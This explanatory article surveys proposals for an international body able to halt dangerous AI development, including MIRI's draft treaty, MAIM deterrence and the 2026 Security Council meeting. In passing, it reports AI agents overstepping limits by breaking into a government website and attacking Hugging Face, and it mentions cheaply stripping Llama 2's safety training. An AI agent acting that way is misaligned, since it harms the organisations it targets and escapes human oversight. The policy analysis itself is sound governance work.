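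The two regimes would also bind different countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-armed states, and the IAEA mainly checks that others don't join them. An AI authority would have to stop projects in the most powerful countries first. It might also need a better record than the NPT's. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI thinks it would not survive a single superintelligence that people could not control.

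### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments once considered a much stronger nuclear authority. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a US plan for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would have owned or managed every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mining, and licensed and inspected the rest. No state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator.

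The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it would have given them up only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also objected to losing its veto in an organisation where America's friends had most of the votes. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept the Security Council from adopting it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

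One failure at the start of the Cold War doesn't prove that strong international control is impossible. But the dispute over who must give up an advantage first would probably return with AI. The leading country will want inspections before it stops, and a country that is behind will suspect that the inspections are meant to keep it behind. MIRI proposes that both stop together, and admits that the United States would lose its technological lead.

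### Certification, licensing and a joint project

Academic proposals differ mainly in what the international body judges. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023), proposes an International AI Organization that would judge countries, certifying those whose regulation of civilian AI met agreed standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The model comes partly from aviation, where an international organisation audits how well governments oversee their airlines.

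Under international licensing, which PauseAI wants, the body would judge individual projects. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes further and proposes a joint project, with one international institution as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The institution's member states would enforce a moratorium on such development everywhere else.

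| Design | Who decides | Voting options and their effects | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Members judge a country's rules | A majority could be enough, because each member controls access to its own market | The country loses trade, but its developers can lawfully continue |
| Licensing | The body judges each project | Majority voting could drive out a host state, while unanimity lets it protect its own company | The project becomes illegal, and the host government must stop it |
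| Joint project | Member governments run the only lawful project | Equal votes favour small states, and votes weighted by money or chips favour the leaders | Members close down any rival project |
| MIRI's treaty | The United States and China | Both must agree | Sanctions, then possibly sabotage or military strikes |

Certification requires the least from governments, but it does not cover military AI and is slow to influence a country that can do without the trade. A joint project makes a breach easier to recognise, because any frontier training outside the project is illegal, however safe it looks. It also requires the most trust, because a single institution would control the most powerful AI in the world.

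### MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI draft is the most detailed plan for an international halt. In the version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues present it as an example of how the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* could work in practice. The plan would stop progress towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

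They argue that the halt has to be global because, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but the rule wasn't enforced elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The rules depend on the size of the training run:

- Above the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal without an exemption.
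- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.

People could keep using existing models. Companies could keep their chips, but within 120 days all except the smallest clusters would have to be in monitored facilities. To enforce the limits on AI research, governments would interview researchers who have worked in restricted areas and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

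An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could take new decisions only if both agreed. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General would do the daily work. If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, the Technical Body could order a pause to one training run or to a whole class of them.

However, either Council member could veto the order. The technical body could therefore stop a French or Brazilian company over its government's objections, but not an American or Chinese one. Surprise inspections also need both members' agreement, so China could block an inspection in China. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes against it within 12 hours.

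If one country suspects another of cheating, the treaty has these steps:

1. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days.
2. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
3. As a last resort, states can take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

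The treaty avoids deadlock by leaving the most dangerous decision to individual states. Any member could take the third step without the Council's prior approval, provided it had credible evidence, acted proportionately, explained itself publicly and stopped once the threat was over. The Council would review the action afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Countries that left or never joined would still face the threat of force.

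### Yudkowsky's case for force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued for military enforcement in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. On that view, a ban is useless if it exempts governments or armies, or if a determined state can ignore it. He wrote that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a breach of the ban more than a war between nations. He accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

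But a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could quickly escalate into a catastrophe of its own. The intelligence behind it could also be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Supporters answer that a credible threat, known in advance, would make strikes rare. The disagreement depends largely on how likely an illegal training run is to end in disaster. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain may find a serious risk of war worth taking, but the case for strikes weakens quickly as that estimate falls.

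Iran provides some evidence that force can be fast but leave inspectors knowing less. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, long before the Board referred the case to the Security Council. Since then, the IAEA has had no access to key facilities and has not been certain what happened to the enriched uranium.

The legal basis for Protective Actions is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues base them on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far this allows states to act before an attack, and a training run that might one day lead to superintelligence is a very distant threat by that standard. Treaty members could promise not to object to strikes on each other, but they could not waive the rights of a country that never joined.

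### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, described a way to restrain the leading states without an international authority, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because the other side can retaliate. Under MAIM, no state would bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run, then attack power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre.

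Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the major powers are already roughly in this position. They want to make it more stable by having states agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities, and give each other more insight into their projects. This requires much less trust than a treaty and applies even to states that would never accept foreign inspectors.

Critics doubt the nuclear comparison. A missile launch is visible and its meaning clear, whereas a decisive advance in AI might look like ordinary computing. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle to see how close a rival was to such an advance, agree on when to act and be confident that sabotage would succeed. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing in the summer of 2026, so a foreign intelligence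 service could easily misread an AI project.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but MAIM requires a state to strike first, while it is still unsure what its rival has built. This gives states an incentive to hide their data centres and move quickly. MAIM is also aimed at bids for dominance, so it offers little protection if several countries build unsafe systems at a similar pace and none pulls ahead. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, relies on other measures, such as chip security, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and smaller groups.

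### The veto of the host states

The countries with the leading developers can refuse to join an authority, or demand a veto as a condition of joining. An authority without them could not stop the most important projects, and one that gives them a veto may not be able to either.

One reply is to design the rules so that a veto upholds a stop instead of blocking it. Under MIRI's rules, a medium-sized training run cannot start unless both the American and Chinese inspectors approve it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar idea. If a participant reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month,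 although Russia and China rejected the move.

Scher and colleagues suggest a hardware version, in which AI chips would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. This could make a halt automatic if a country left the agreement. It would also let foreign governments shut down a large part of that country's economy, and the secure chips it requires don't yet exist at scale. Voting rules can make states' consent last longer, but states would still have to agree to the arrangement first.

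### Models that nobody can recall

A halt comes too late for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The authority can order the developer to take the files down, but it cannot delete everyone's copies.

Scher and colleagues accept this. Their cap on retraining released models should slow the creation of much stronger versions, but small changes can also be harmful. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models with a single chip and less than $200 per model, using too little compute for any realistic limit to have stopped them.

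Control over chips still helps, since running a very large model for many users takes a lot of hardware. It helps less against a small group that needs only a few answers. An authority would therefore have to test open-weight models before release and be able to refuse permission. Restricting release would also hurt outside researchers, who use open models to study safety, and smaller countries, which use them to avoid depending on foreign companies.

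### Capture and abuse of power

An authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI could also stop competitors or critics. It would know where the chips are and what companies are training, and under MIRI's plan it would track researchers' jobs too. Companies could capture it less visibly, since they employ many of the experts it would need and would benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

Inspection bodies have been misused. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM as a precedent for enforcement, but its reported use for spying also gives states a reason to be careful about whom they let in.

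MIRI replies that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Scher and colleagues think their treaty carries less risk of permanent tyranny, and suggest narrow powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, the world would accept new surveillance and limits on research without facing an imminent danger.

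Shared control offers limited protection because only two governments would share it. The United States and China could amend the treaty without any other member's consent, and either could prevent the limits from being relaxed. Other countries might reasonably see this as a cartel. Adding states to the Council or creating an appeals court would make abuse harder but decisions slower. The treaty also has no end date. If it expired automatically, the two powers would have to justify the restrictions again, but a government that wanted to race would know exactly how long it had to wait.

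## Which governments would agree, and who opposes the idea

An authority to halt AI would need the consent of the United States and China, because most leading developers are based there. The US government rejects the idea outright. China supports international governance of AI, but in terms too general to show whether it would obey an order to stop. Most of the pressure for stronger rules comes from governments with few frontier developers.

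### Four summits without an enforceable limit

| Summit | Main result | US and Chinese positions | Who could stop a dangerous project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Both signed | Nobody |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep below set thresholds | The US signed a separate ministerial statement on such thresholds, and China did not | The company itself |
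| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed, and the US refused | Nobody |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Both endorsed it | Nobody |

The Seoul promise came closest to a power to halt AI, but each company set its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them.

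Official support in the United States rose in 2023 and fell by 2025. President Biden's government made companies report their largest training runs. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, brought AI to the UN Security Council, in a meeting recorded in the Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the order behind the reporting rule. Three weeks later, in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

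Britain hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and now promises to put AI at the top of the agenda when it leads the G20 in 2027.

The pattern fits less well elsewhere. China's public position has hardly changed, and the UN created two new AI bodies in August 2025, during the supposed slump. No leading government backed an international power to halt AI in 2023, although willingness to discuss catastrophic risk rose that year. China Daily (2023) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity in July 2023. The models he mentioned included the IAEA, but also the UN's climate panel, which only assesses evidence.

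Government interest in AI has revived, at least as measured by speeches. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That month, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched an appeal to consider a new standards body. It started with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Four days later, 26 countries supported it, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), which describes it as a call for mandatory safety tests and independent audits. Neither the United States nor China joined.

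Britain's plan is also weaker than a power to halt. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
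- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail requires somebody who can intervene, but the plan creates no international body to do it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that even without such a body, the plan needs American and Chinese support.

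### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its presidency of the Council in September 2026 to call a meeting on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. The Council had discussed AI before, but never with this focus. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June.

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, spoke first. He warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, and said that no country could contain these risks alone. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licences for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security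 Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. He argued that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. His requests to governments were milder. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he mainly asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries can compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reports and secure channels for sharing information about new threats.

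Dario Amodei of Anthropic first proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He then asked for ways to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. He wanted stronger global standards for disclosing incidents, and suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. But he warned against frightening, science-fiction descriptions of AI, and thought the greater danger was powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries.

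None of the four proposed an international body that could order AI to be halted. Bengio came closest by proposing a regulator that issues licences and could therefore refuse them.

The governments disagreed about much more than the briefers did. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right that they could not prevent disaster alone, and wanted a single set of global safety standards. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. He said AI should advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and that countries should write the rules together under the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said each state should set its own controls.

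China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also criticized countries that form technology cliques and force others to take sides, plainly meaning the United States.

The American speaker, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that fears about AI did not justify pausing its development or trying to "constrain it with new global governance structure", as quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that he urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share what worked.

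### The American position

Kratsios had already told a Security Council debate a year earlier that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. In February 2026 the United States even voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel, which can only publish evidence. The General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

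The day before the 2026 Council meeting, Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" and said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He had earlier dismissed the existential threat from AI as a hoax.

Trump's government does use power over AI companies at home. Roytburg reports that it stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that Trump claimed to already have enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. So the White House is willing to delay a model itself but objects to anyone else doing so.

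Two steps in late September show how much cooperation the US government will accept. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, is voluntary, so it gives nobody the legal authority to stop a company that breaks it. The other step is a hotline with China for AI incidents, part of what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal between the two countries. The hotline can help one government warn the other about an escaped AI agent, but it doesn't let either inspect or close the other's laboratories.

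The hotline's powers are modest, but it matters because each side has to decide what counts as an incident worth reporting, and a body with the power to halt AI would have to make a similar decision. The hotline is also an arrangement directly between the two governments, which seems to be the form of cooperation this White House accepts most easily.

### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

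China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The UN suits China because every country has an equal vote in the General Assembly, where China has many friends among developing countries, and China has a veto in the Security Council. A UN process also gives China a way to object to American limits on chip exports. None of this commits China to accepting foreign inspectors. China regulates AI at home, with rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content, but its own officials enforce those rules.

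China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the treaty to create it. Besides China, the founders include Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Guterres attended the ceremony.

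China says WAICO's purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. That stated purpose does not include the power to inspect a developer or halt a model. Even if WAICO acquired such powers later, they would not apply to American companies, because the United States is not a founding member.

China's support for open-weight models could also become an obstacle. At the Council, Fu urged other countries to promote open-source AI. If a halting authority blocked the release of some open-weight models, it would heavily affect Chinese developers.

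### What the UN has built so far

In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office, among other measures. It had considered a powerful agency, but did not recommend any new agency at that stage. It said that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce.

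All 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact that month and promised to cooperate more closely on AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion that cannot make binding decisions. The first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

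That may not change soon. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that they will not come up for review until 2027 or 2028. States can propose a resolution at any time, but he thinks persuading Washington to trust the UN with a larger role would be "an extremely uphill task".

UN officials have gone further than their member states. The human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants international red lines. When Guterres set his one-year target for a global framework in November, he said international oversight was needed to keep AI under human control, Euronews reported. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

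### The case against

Kratsios argues from sovereignty that governments should make and control their own AI policy. An elected government answers to its voters if it closes a data centre by mistake, whereas an international official does not. Supporters of an international body reply that states often use their sovereignty to accept limits. The United States, for example, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has let international inspectors into its chemical plants. But Congress gave the president the right to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and an AI treaty would probably attract the same exception. The better reply is that unregulated AI can violate sovereignty too. Australia had no say in the test that sent an American company's agent into an Australian government website.

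In a 2025 interview, Vance worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. A treaty doesn't remove this danger, because a rival might sign it and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

But that convention had no inspectors, so the case supports strong verification at least as much as it supports having no treaty. Whether inspectors could catch cheating in AI depends on methods that still need years of work. Bengio rejected the premise of the race argument, telling the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that companies could slow down if they chose. His reply is convincing for American companies, which could agree on limits under American law, but less so for two governments that distrust each other. The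 race argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it built, which the other side doubts.

Some opponents think that the big companies would benefit most. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, argued in 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. A company with thousands of staff can pay for licences and audits more easily than a start-up can. The usual answer is to regulate only the largest training runs, which small companies can't afford. Altman, who runs one of the leading companies, told the Council that standards should not lock in the existing leaders. A high threshold would answer Ng's objection well at first, but better algorithms would force regulators to keep lowering it, and it could then cover smaller companies.

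Delangue's concern about open-source AI comes from experience. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, Hugging Face, it relied on a Chinese model to help defend itself because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Rules that limit who can use a capable model may keep it from defenders while attackers ignore the rules. One reply is that developers could give vetted defenders special access. That would help a known company like Hugging Face, but it would be slower to reach a small hospital or a poor country. Another reply is that attackers can use an unrestricted model too, and they need to find only one weak point while defenders have to protect them all. Delangue isn't against international rules, and his proposal on agents' records is tougher than much of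 what governments have asked for.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the most sweeping case for speed. In a 2023 manifesto, he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a halt that delayed this by two years would lead to two million deaths, or about 0.02% of the world's 8.2 billion people.

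2 × 1 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.024%

On these numbers, the halt saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.024 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the threshold would be only about 1.5 points. But the halt that MIRI proposes could last decades, and a twenty-year halt would make both thresholds ten times as large. The result also depends on the halt making people safer. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, as Trump does, or overblown, as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang does, will see only the lives lost to the delay.

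### What the public thinks

Polls find wide support for international rules on AI, although pollsters rarely say what those rules would involve. The broadest survey comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Asked what kinds of AI regulation they thought necessary, 76 per cent chose international laws and regulation, and 69 per cent chose regulation by their own government. Respondents could choose both, so the result doesn't show that people would let a world body overrule their own country.

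Polls have also found majority support for a ban. In a 2023 survey of American adults by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 63 per cent supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent supported a similar ban. We cannot tell from either result whether people would still favour a ban if other countries ignored it.

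Trust may be harder to win than agreement in principle. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. MIRI's treaty would put the United States and China in charge.
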